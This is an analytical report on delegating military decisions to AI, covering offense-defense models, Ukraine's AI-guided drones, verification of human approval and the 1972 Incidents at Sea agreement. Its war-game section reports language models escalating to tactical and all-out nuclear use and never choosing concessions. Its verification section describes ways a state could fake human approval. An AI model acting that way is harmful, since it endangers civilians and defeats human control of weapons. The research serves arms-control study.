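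Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how the balance between attack and defence shifts when both sides increase their efforts. The question matters here because AI in effect multiplies the weapons a state can field and the software flaws it can find.

Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that in ground invasions and cyber attacks, growth in both sides' resources helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A thinly spread defender leaves gaps, and a bigger attacking force gets more through them, but a defender with enough resources can cover everything. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

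A system with ten undiscovered flaws illustrates their cyber model. The attacker and defender search independently, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If each side finds two, the attacker has on average 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 flaws that the defender missed. This average rises to 2.5 if each finds five, falls back to 1.6 if each finds eight, and reaches zero if each finds all ten.

Those figures describe rivals that automate equally, so they compare R with P. The same formula can also compare T with S. Suppose each state searches its own systems for flaws to repair and its rival's for flaws to exploit, and automation raises the number of flaws each search finds from two to eight.

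| | The rival doesn't automate | The rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **This state doesn't automate** | Can exploit 1.6 flaws, exposed to 1.6 | Can exploit 0.4, exposed to 6.4 |
| **This state automates** | Can exploit 6.4, exposed to 0.4 | Can exploit 1.6, exposed to 1.6 |

A state that automates alone gains a large advantage, but if both states automate, neither gains on the other. Mutual restraint would therefore save them only the expense and the accidents. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that attackers' and defenders' highly optimised tools may find the same flaws more often than human searchers do, which would help the defender. A government could also automate the search for flaws without delegating the decision to use them. Having a person approve each attack would take some time, but the government would still find just as many flaws.

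Missile attacks follow another pattern, in which growth on both sides favours the attacker. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, both miss 9% of the time. About one missile gets through from a salvo of ten and about nine from a salvo of 100, even though the ship has fired ten times as many interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever block every path to the ship, because the interceptors would interfere with one another.

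Defending drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that a large enough defending swarm could close every gap. In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) expect networked attacking swarms to be able to overwhelm even the most advanced defences. If Garfinkel and Dafoe are right, attackers could have the advantage at some swarm sizes and defenders at others.

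### Measuring the balance

Critics of this approach say that the offense-defense balance has no agreed definition and can't be measured. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann replied by defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe's examples show that this ratio can change with the defender's spending. Glaser and Kaufmann treat the advantage of striking first separately. With delegation, that advantage may be the larger part of T, because removing human approval saves seconds or minutes, which matter most in an opening strike.

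Leaders act on what they believe the balance between attack and defence to be, even when they are wrong. Van Evera, a political scientist who defends the theory, worried about illusions that attack is easy, and admitted that he could not say how to control them because their origins are obscure. A government that wrongly believed autonomous weapons made attack easy would overestimate T and might delegate for no good reason.

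A smaller advantage for the attacker is not always safer. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states fare worst when the attacker's advantage is moderate, because they need large arsenals to deter attack and the wars that still break out are large. When the advantage is very big, war is likely but tends to be quicker and less destructive.

### Evidence from Ukraine

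The war in Ukraine offers the most evidence from combat. Pilots steer small explosive drones by radio, and jamming can cut the link before a drone reaches its target. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official put the hit rate of manually controlled drones at 30–50%, down from earlier levels, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

Engineers responded by letting software fly the last stretch. The pilot chooses a target, the software locks on to it, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if the link to the pilot fails. Breaking Defense (2025) said such drones were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remotely controlled ones. It also reported the analyst Kateryna Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from 0.5%.

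The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, since four times even the lower rate of 30% is more than 100%. The larger improvement may apply only where jamming is so heavy that manually flown drones rarely hit anything.

Later reports give few numbers but describe the same change. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot said he could not have hit an apparent tank 20 kilometres away without the guidance. According to the newsletter Trench Art, short-range drones received AI guidance on a large scale from 2025 and longer-range ones from 2026. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites a Russian Telegram channel that put the success rate of one AI-guided drone, the Hornet, above 80%. The channel had no obvious reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian weapon's success, though it may have wanted to alarm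 Russian commanders. If the figures are right, a rise from 30% to 80% would cut the drones needed per hit from about 3.3 to 1.25.

Some of these gains may not last, and AI is not the only way to get them. A drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles poorly. He expected more use of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Russian guided bombs also became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. Researchers quoted in Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) credit better satellite guidance. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses decoy targets as a way to counter AI guidance now that jamming may be losing its effect.

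These hit rates are also weak evidence about delegating the decision to strike, the most contested kind of delegation, because in most of these attacks a person still picks the target and delegates only the final approach. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concludes that the systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. That had changed little by mid-2026, when Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) reported that pilots still flew the drones manually to the target area and that full autonomy was perhaps technically possible but hardly desirable militarily.

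Jamming could still push armies further towards autonomy. ARI considers a broken communications link the best military argument for it, because a weapon that depends on the link would stop working. A mistake is also hardest to correct when the link is broken, since nobody can call the weapon back.

The war also shows that these weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Ukrainian interceptors have made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russia's Shahed-type attack drones since November 2025, according to Varenikova (2026) in the *New York Times*. The software locks on and completes the strike, much as it does in an attack on a truck. With more autonomy, interceptors could launch as soon as radar detected a raid. Even drones that strike convoys may favour the defending country, because an army that can't move supplies safely can't easily advance. A higher hit rate therefore increases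 the benefit of delegating without necessarily making conquest easier.

### War games and simulated crises

Two heavily automated forces have never fought a war, so researchers use war games. In a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, language models and national security experts played the same US–China crisis. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in how the researchers framed the scenario had a big effect on the models.

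*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with graduate students who had played four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and the Arctic. The models received the same briefings and menu of actions as the students. In the first round, the closest model chose the same action as the students 54% of the time. In the second round, no model matched them more than a third of the time. Both the students and the models tended to choose more severe actions as the crisis went on.

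Neither study let players decide whether to delegate, so neither measures T directly. They do suggest that delegating has a drawback. A government that handed over crisis decisions could get choices its own officials would not have made, and the difference might grow as the crisis continued.

Most of the other evidence comes from models playing one another. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models, each of which ran eight imaginary nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five escalated, even when the starting scenario was neutral.

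Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral version with one small model, ten times for each setting. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. The instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. The original result therefore depended heavily on the instructions. A military could probably get a calmer adviser if it wanted one, and presumably a more aggressive one too.

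Payne ran 21 games in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Both sides sent nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 95% of the games, and each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the simulation's random accidents escalated an already extreme move by GPT-5.2 to all-out war.

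GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. If the pattern is real, it matters for delegation because governments are most tempted to delegate when time is short, and software that was cautious in trials without time pressure could behave very differently in a crisis.

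The largest recent test gives much lower rates. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 escalation scenarios, varying the country and the wording and asking each version five times. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and nuclear use alone in fewer than 2%. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some attempts but not others. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

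The language of the prompt can change what a model recommends. In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested the security dilemma directly. Models could attack or do nothing, with preferences ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each version had 80 games.

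| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players, known to last ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who could exchange messages | 42.5% |

The collapse in the ten-round games fits the theory that a known last round destroys cooperation. The drop when players could talk is more encouraging because their messages were not binding. But the models may be reproducing arguments they learned from the same theory, and Chupilkin warns against applying the results to states. The prompt also stated that attacking alone was best, so the experiment cannot show whether that is true in a real conflict.

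The simulations are useful evidence about what software might do if a government put it in charge, but weak evidence about how governments behave. The rates vary with the prompt, the country and the model, and the tested models are already behind the best available. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. An army would have to test the exact system it meant to use, because a different prompt or set of tools could change the results.

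### Two automated forces

Two forces can also escalate because of how their software interacts, even if neither program is aggressive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A large investor's program was selling futures contracts at a pace tied to the volume of trading. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Prices plunged within minutes, although each program was following its rules and none of the owners wanted a crash. Prices began to recover after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

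Suppose two fleets use software that answers every attack with 80% of the force it detects. If their sensors are accurate, each reply is smaller than the last, in line with Axelrod's advice to retaliate with slightly less than the provocation. But if sensors on both sides overestimate incoming fire by half, each reply is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times the attack that prompted it. After 20 exchanges, or ten minutes at 30 seconds an exchange, the firing is about 38 times as heavy as at the start. Officers who had to approve each reply might notice that the reports made no sense, or simply slow the escalation.

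*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a more extreme version, in which armies program their "red lines" into drone fleets and each automated response crosses another of the other side's red lines until the war is global. Real fleets run out of missiles, though. The scenario also includes almost no politics, whereas real leaders can order a ceasefire if their orders still reach the weapons.

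Rival navies, though, have no equivalent of the market's circuit breakers, and they can't undo a sinking as an exchange can cancel bad trades. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, suggests that nuclear powers hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Each government could install firebreaks in its own systems without needing a shared institution like an exchange.

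This kind of accident requires both sides to act at machine speed, so it lowers P, the payoff when both delegate, much more than T, the payoff for delegating alone. The stag hunt depends on the opposite assumption, that the risk falls mostly on a lone delegator. If P falls from 1 to −1 while T stays at 4, R at 3 and S at 0, the game becomes chicken, in which a state's best reply is to hold back if its rival delegates and to delegate if its rival holds back. Each state then has a reason to delegate first and leave the other to be careful. The risk of machine-speed escalation is therefore a good argument for mutual restraint, but it does little to discourage the first state from delegating.

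### Where the gain from delegating alone is large

T differs so much between decisions that a single answer for "military AI" would be misleading. The estimates below are judgments from uneven evidence.

| Decision | Gain from delegating alone | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Firing at a missile about to hit a ship | Real, but it costs the rival little | Trials against very large salvos |
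| Steering a drone's last stretch | Substantial under heavy jamming, less elsewhere | Hit rates for the same drones in the same sector, with the software on and off |
| Choosing targets for a drone swarm | Unknown; very large if one strike could disable a fleet | Exercises against a defending swarm, with and without human approval of targets |
| Launching a cyber attack | Large for finding flaws, unknown for the decision to attack | How often both sides' tools find the same flaws, and how much an approval delays an attack |
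| Launching nuclear weapons | Small for a state whose forces would survive a first strike, possibly larger for a weaker one | Whether AI can find submarines and mobile launchers reliably |

Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which Payne cites, complicate the nuclear estimate by suggesting that automated nuclear threats could be more credible because they reduce human control. A state might then gain from appearing to delegate, even if it would never want the machine to carry out the threat. But the gain would vanish if the machine were likely to launch by mistake.

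Evidence on drone swarms does not yet separate the value of fast software from the value of removing the person. Armies can test this by giving two teams the same drones and requiring a person to approve targets in only one team. If approval takes ten seconds in an hour-long attack, T is barely above R. If the swarm has to react to defences within a second or two, waiting for approval may make the attack fail. The trials would have to be realistic, because software trained in one place can fail in another. ARI gives the example of a model trained on aerial images of Houston, which would do poorly over Russia or Germany.

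Governments that run these trials have good reasons to keep the results secret, since the results would reveal weaknesses as well as strengths. Each rival may therefore have to guess the other's T, and a wrong guess could end restraint.

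## Can a rival tell whether a human still decides?

A state in the repeated game might need a 6% or a 94% chance of detecting a breach in each round, depending on how much the other side would gain from it. For delegation, even 6% may be hard to reach, because a rival can stop asking people to approve its strikes without building or moving anything that a satellite could see.

### The same drone, with and without approval

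A drone that waits for a person to approve each target can be physically identical to one that doesn't. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other experts who want limits on military robots. They pointed out that a weapon under human control may already be able to find, track and rank targets, and need only the operator's signal to fire. Making it fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. They thought it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and expected states to reject the attempt as far too intrusive.

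Lamberth and Scharre write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a rival may be able to photograph a vehicle's sensors but not the algorithm that uses them. They add that a rival probably couldn't observe limits on AI in nuclear command at all. Most of the promises that governments have made are about nuclear command.

Inspectors have told lookalike weapons apart before by measuring a physical difference. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors used a detector to measure the neutrons they emitted. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers are learning to work out what happens inside a neural network,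 but their methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept. Even a perfect method might not reveal whether a human must approve a decision, because that requirement may exist only in an officer's orders.

Gubrud and Altmann were more hopeful about enforcing a ban on developing autonomous weapons. They expected that effective ones would need extensive testing under full autonomous control, which a state would struggle to hide on a large scale. The Shenzhen understanding, as described so far, contains no such ban, so a rival that saw the tests would learn only that the software existed.

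### When an approval is a decision

Automation bias can make human approval meaningless. The bias is hard to measure even in a laboratory, and harder for a rival to judge from another country.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people. Each participant briefly saw eight images, each marked as enemy or civilian, and then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot warned participants that it could be wrong, but they didn't know its opinions were random.

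When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72.1% of trials, but after a disagreement their final answers were right in only 53.8%, little better than chance. Reversing answers at random at that rate would have lowered their accuracy to about 46%. They did somewhat better because they changed wrong answers more often than right ones.

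People with military training seem to defer less to AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice, sometimes from an AI system, and could change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed, against 9% for members of the public of similar age and education. For trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

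Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45% of trials. Some of those people may simply have trusted their first answer. The public also took the test three years before the cadets, when AI was less familiar.

The closest test to real targeting found no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract is reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a targeting system that armed forces use. The participants distrusted the AI, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes an experiment he ran with two colleagues that gave the same result. People were more willing to approve a strike based on a human officer's information than on the software's, and the gap closed when they received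 more detail. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

These experiments suggest that whether an approval is a real decision depends on the operator's training, the information on the screen and how sure the operator was beforehand, though none of them reproduced a long night of real strikes under pressure from commanders. Time matters too, but the cadets did reasonably well with ten seconds or less. According to early reports from Gaza, Israeli officers had only seconds to judge targets proposed by the Lavender system. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept.

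A rival can't tell from a mistake whether a human or a machine made the decision, either. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it. A foreign government that saw only the missile strike could easily have blamed Aegis.

### What has made arms control work

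Whether rivals can check each other's compliance is one of several factors that determine whether they can limit a weapon. Lamberth and Scharre drew these factors from past attempts at arms control and divide them into desirability (whether states want the limit) and feasibility (whether they could keep it). The last column below shows how the factors apply to pledges about delegation.

| Factor | Limits are more likely to last when | For a pledge to keep people deciding |
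|---|---|---|
| Military value (desirability) | The weapon gives no unique advantage | Favourable for nuclear launch, doubtful for drone swarms |
| Perceived horror (desirability) | People see the weapon as cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising | An accidental war would be destabilising, but no such war has yet shocked anyone |
| Clarity (feasibility) | The rule is simple and has no exceptions | "Major military actions" is unclear |
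| Ability to comply (feasibility) | Forces are unlikely to break the rule by accident | Tired operators may stop checking without their government knowing |
| Ability to verify (feasibility) | Rivals can see a breach | Poor |
| Number of countries (feasibility) | Few have to agree | Two for a US–China pledge, many more for cheap drones |

A weapon's military value tends to matter more than its horror when states decide whether to give it up. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but states have given up chemical weapons much more widely because chemical weapons are less useful. The ability to comply also matters, because a rival can mistake an accident for a deliberate violation. Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities early in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin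 in reply, and the restraint collapsed.

A treaty can succeed without inspectors, but each state needs some way to observe its rival. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists several treaties that had no inspectors, including the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty probably had none because governments assumed they could see one another's battleships under construction. Observation matters because compliance in war depends heavily on reciprocity. The paper cites James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

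### Hard to see and used everywhere

Political scientists have compared 24 kinds of weapon technology, from early firearms to cyber weapons, to find out when checking becomes impossible. They graded each on two properties:

- **Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can separate military from civilian use. The researchers judged it from a technology's physical features, how states develop it, how they deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from civilian to military use.
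- **Integration** is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. The researchers judged it from the range of jobs it does and the cost of each additional unit.

Some technologies changed category over time, which produced 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970. Agreements were easiest to check | 16 cases, including warships. States relied on spying or on tightly limited inspections |
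| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some agreements, with intrusive inspections for nuclear plants | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. One agreement, on biological weapons, which lacked effective checks |

Soviet missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets between the 1960s and the early 1970s. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for space flight. American negotiators therefore wanted to inspect both programs, and the Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet military was putting its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on well-known launch pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

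By contrast, three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Both superpowers had come to depend on satellites for many purposes by the 1970s, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. American officials thought that inspections thorough enough to be useful would expose too much.

The researchers expect military AI to belong with drones and cyber weapons, where nearly every attempt at control has failed. They suggest limiting what states do with AI, because others can observe actions more easily than software, but a state could then respond only after the damage is done. Their conclusion is somewhat uncertain because they both devised the theory and graded the cases. Delegation also poses a different problem, since a rival has to distinguish two military uses of the same weapon, one with human approval and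 one without. Those uses are harder to tell apart, but an approval is a much smaller thing to check than a country's whole use of AI.

### Why a state might refuse to prove its innocence

A government that is keeping its promise could in principle settle any doubt by letting its rival inspect. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) therefore argues that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why states seldom limit arms. Its explanation is that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying.

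In their model, one state may arm and another may monitor it. A deal works only if monitoring makes detection likely enough that the first state would rather comply than cheat, without giving the second state so much useful information that it would rather break the deal and attack, or build up its own forces. If the least monitoring that would deter cheating already reveals that much, no deal can work, however much both sides would gain from one.

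The payoffs used earlier show how this could happen with delegation. Suppose T is 11 and δ is 0.9, so that each side must have a 44% chance of catching a breach. Spying alone gives each side only a 10% chance. Inspections of command posts would raise it to 60%, which would be enough if T stayed at 11. But the inspectors also learn where the command posts are and how to jam them, which makes a surprise attack more rewarding and raises T to 20. Each side now needs a 94% chance of catching a breach, so the inspections have made the pledge harder to keep. The figures are invented, but Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in real cases.

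After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's belief that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. He had no secret programme to protect, but the obstruction prolonged suspicion and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to check on Germany. Together with the Cold War, these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

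A command post is an especially bad place to admit a rival's inspectors, because an inspector who learns how long approvals take also learns how long the host needs to respond to an attack.

### Inspecting the design

The most direct check is to examine a weapon's software and confirm that the weapon can't fire without a signal from an operator. This would show only how that weapon worked on the day of the inspection. Lamberth and Scharre note that the owner could install different software after the inspectors left, much faster than it could build another missile.

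To show a rival that a weapon still requires human approval, its owner could install devices that report every change to the weapon's software, or build the approval requirement into hardware that nobody can rewrite. The reporting devices might cause a crisis if a navy's harmless update set off an alarm for its rival just before a conflict. Fixed hardware avoids that risk, but inspectors could vouch only for the weapons they had seen. With either method, the owner could still have software send the approval from the operator's end of the link, and the weapon would behave exactly as its certified design required.

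Rivals could also limit things they can see instead of software. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of banning all small armed drones, whether or not a person controls them. Such a ban would be easier to check, but armies would lose a weapon that has become central to the war in Ukraine, and few would accept that.

### Sealing a record of each approval

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking each use of a weapon after the event. Their system uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The steps are:

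1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A sealed device on the console calculates a hash of the record and stores it with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because all parties would know how it works.
3. The console sends this hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which has separately recorded when the weapon fired.
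4. Inspectors from an international body regularly collect the hashes and check that the boxes still work. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If a strike looks suspicious, the inspectors ask for its record and recalculate the hash. A match proves that nobody has altered the record, and the times show whether the command came before the shot.

The system goes some way to meeting Coe and Vaynman's two requirements, because inspectors see a full record only when they have grounds to ask for it. But a thief who stole the database could still read the times, and so learn how many shots the force had fired and when, which would interest any enemy. Gubrud and Altmann's claim that the thief would find only "strings of gibberish" is therefore not quite right.

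A matching hash shows that the record hasn't changed since the box sealed it, but not that the record was true when sealed. A state could feed the console a staged or computer-generated video, which is far easier to make now than it was in 2013. It could also have an operator at the console press a key whenever a light came on, which would produce a genuine record even though the operator had decided nothing.

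Gubrud and Altmann tried to prevent this with a strict standard that requires the commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment of it. Most targeting software exists to supply that assessment, so modern armies would probably refuse the standard.

If jamming cut a drone's link during an attack that a pilot had properly ordered, the weapon's box might never receive the hash, and an honest state's records would have the same kind of gaps as a cheat's. A state could also use weapons it had never registered. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose adding routine site inspections and ordinary intelligence-gathering, which they expect to reveal any violation large enough to matter strategically.

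Random audits could strengthen the scheme. If 5% of strikes had no approval on file, inspectors who checked 50 strikes at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. They would need a strike list that the state hadn't edited, which only the boxes on the weapons could supply.

### Watching exercises

A state could invite its rival to watch an exercise in which officers approve every target. The observers would learn that the force can fight that way, and roughly how long its approvals take. They could then compare its conduct in a war with what they saw in the exercise.

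Observers at a rival's military exercises would learn little about its intentions. The hosts could follow one procedure for visitors and another in combat, or deliberately approve slowly to hide how fast they can work. An honest force would also have reason to hide its speed, which is a military secret. Exercises are probably most useful for showing a rival what an approval consists of, which the pledges leave undefined.

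### Checking computers

Most of the recent proposals for verifying agreements on AI concern the computers used to train advanced models. The devices Aarne and Petrie proposed in 2025 would monitor chips, and Gan's 2026 estimates cover a pause in developing the most advanced AI.

Both fit poorly with decisions on the battlefield. Lamberth and Scharre explain that training a large model takes enormous computing power but running it takes much less. Once a state has trained its targeting software, nothing has to change at a data centre when the state stops asking for human approval. Computer checks suit the AI companies better, because a model that chooses and runs its own experiments needs a data centre, and the owner's systems can log each job and who started it. But the logs would have the same weakness as a glass box, because a scientist's name on a job doesn't prove that the scientist chose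 it.

### Judging from the pace of strikes

Even without access to the command post, a rival can count strikes. If they come faster than people could approve them, software must be making some of the decisions.

Campaign totals are too crude to show whether a human still decides. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, with help from the Maven Smart System, a US targeting platform. That is one every 86 seconds, but 20 officers working round the clock would each have had almost half an hour per target. The total reached 13,000 within a month, which is a slower average pace. AI can also raise the pace without making the decision. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 targets in a year and a system proposes 50 a day, but people could still examine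 all 50.

A single squadron gives a sharper test. Suppose a rival believes that a drone squadron has four operators, and that each needs at least 30 seconds to look at a target and approve it. In ten minutes the squadron could approve 4 × 600/30 = 80 strikes. The rival counts 120. Any of the following would account for the difference:

| What may have happened | Has the squadron broken a promise that a person approves each strike? |
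|---|---|
| Six operators were on duty | No |
| Four operators took 20 seconds each | No, unless 20 seconds is too short to count |
| Operators approved 40 single targets and 40 pairs | Depends on whether one approval may cover two targets |
| Officers had approved 40 of the targets the night before | Depends on how long an approval lasts |
| Software chose 40 of the targets | Yes |

The rival would have to count many more strikes to rule out hurried human approvals. If an operator can decide in seven seconds, the shortest time the cadets had, four operators could approve about 340 strikes in ten minutes. That limit holds only if the rival is right about the number of operators, who may be in another country.

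The rival might still shift its estimate. Suppose it began with a 20% suspicion that the squadron had delegated, and thinks such a burst would occur on 60% of days if it had and 15% if it hadn't. After seeing one burst, it should raise that probability to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.12), or 50%. Retaliating on that basis would punish an innocent squadron half the time. Seeing more bursts wouldn't help much, because a squadron with two extra operators would produce them every day.

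The pace of strikes is more useful as a limit on cheating. A squadron that delegates in secret has to stay below about 80 strikes in ten minutes to avoid suspicion, so it gives up most of the speed that made delegation attractive and gains less than it would from an open breach. This limit works only where the advantage of delegating is speed over many strikes. It would do little against a drone that chooses its own target because jamming has cut its link, and nothing against a single opening salvo.

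Inspectors could also combine sealed records with strike counts. The count would give them grounds to ask about those ten minutes, and the records would show how many operators had been on duty, how long each approval took and how many targets it covered. That would resolve every case in the table except the one in which an operator approved forty software-chosen targets without really looking at them. Inspectors would also need the state's cooperation while its drones were in combat, so they might not get an answer until the war was over.

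## The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement and other rules of conduct

A state can't easily see who approves its rival's strikes, but it can see how the rival's ships and aircraft behave. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for how their warships and military aircraft would act near one another. The agreement has outlasted the Cold War, and some analysts want similar rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft.

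### From collisions to an agreement

During the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into a worldwide one, and its crews met American crews far more often. Both sides flew low over each other's ships, bumped hulls and staged mock attacks. Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan while the Walker was trying to keep them from disrupting flights from an aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968. That May a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making another close pass of the carrier USS Essex, killing the bomber's crew. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes both accidents.

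The Soviet government accepted the offer in November 1970. In *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, Redden and Saunders (2012) think fear of escalation was probably the main reason. Earlier clashes in the air had involved a few planes directed from the ground, but a collision at sea could draw in every warship nearby before leaders had time to think. A Soviet interpreter at the talks said privately that naval leaders doubted whether some of their young captains were mature or skilled enough. Soviet spy ships had also begun to work off American coasts, where they were as easy to harass as American ones were near the Soviet Union. Relations between the two governments were also improving.

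Naval staffs negotiated the text in two nine-day sessions, away from publicity, according to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The Federation of American Scientists summarises its terms, which required crews to:

- stay well clear of the other side's ships, including when spying on them
- keep out of the other side's formations
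- refrain from mock attacks, which included aiming weapons, and from shining lights on a ship's bridge
- use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together or when submarines were exercising nearby
- give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.

Each navy would send complaints through its attaché in the other's capital, and the two would meet every year to review them. In 1973 they extended the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships.

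The agreement didn't limit the size or weapons of either fleet. It applied only on the high seas and, at American insistence, had no rules for encounters between submarines. The Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. Moss (2018), writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, says the two governments reached agreement only because the Soviet side accepted general wording, with a promise that they could return to the question. The two governments have never settled the question of minimum distances.

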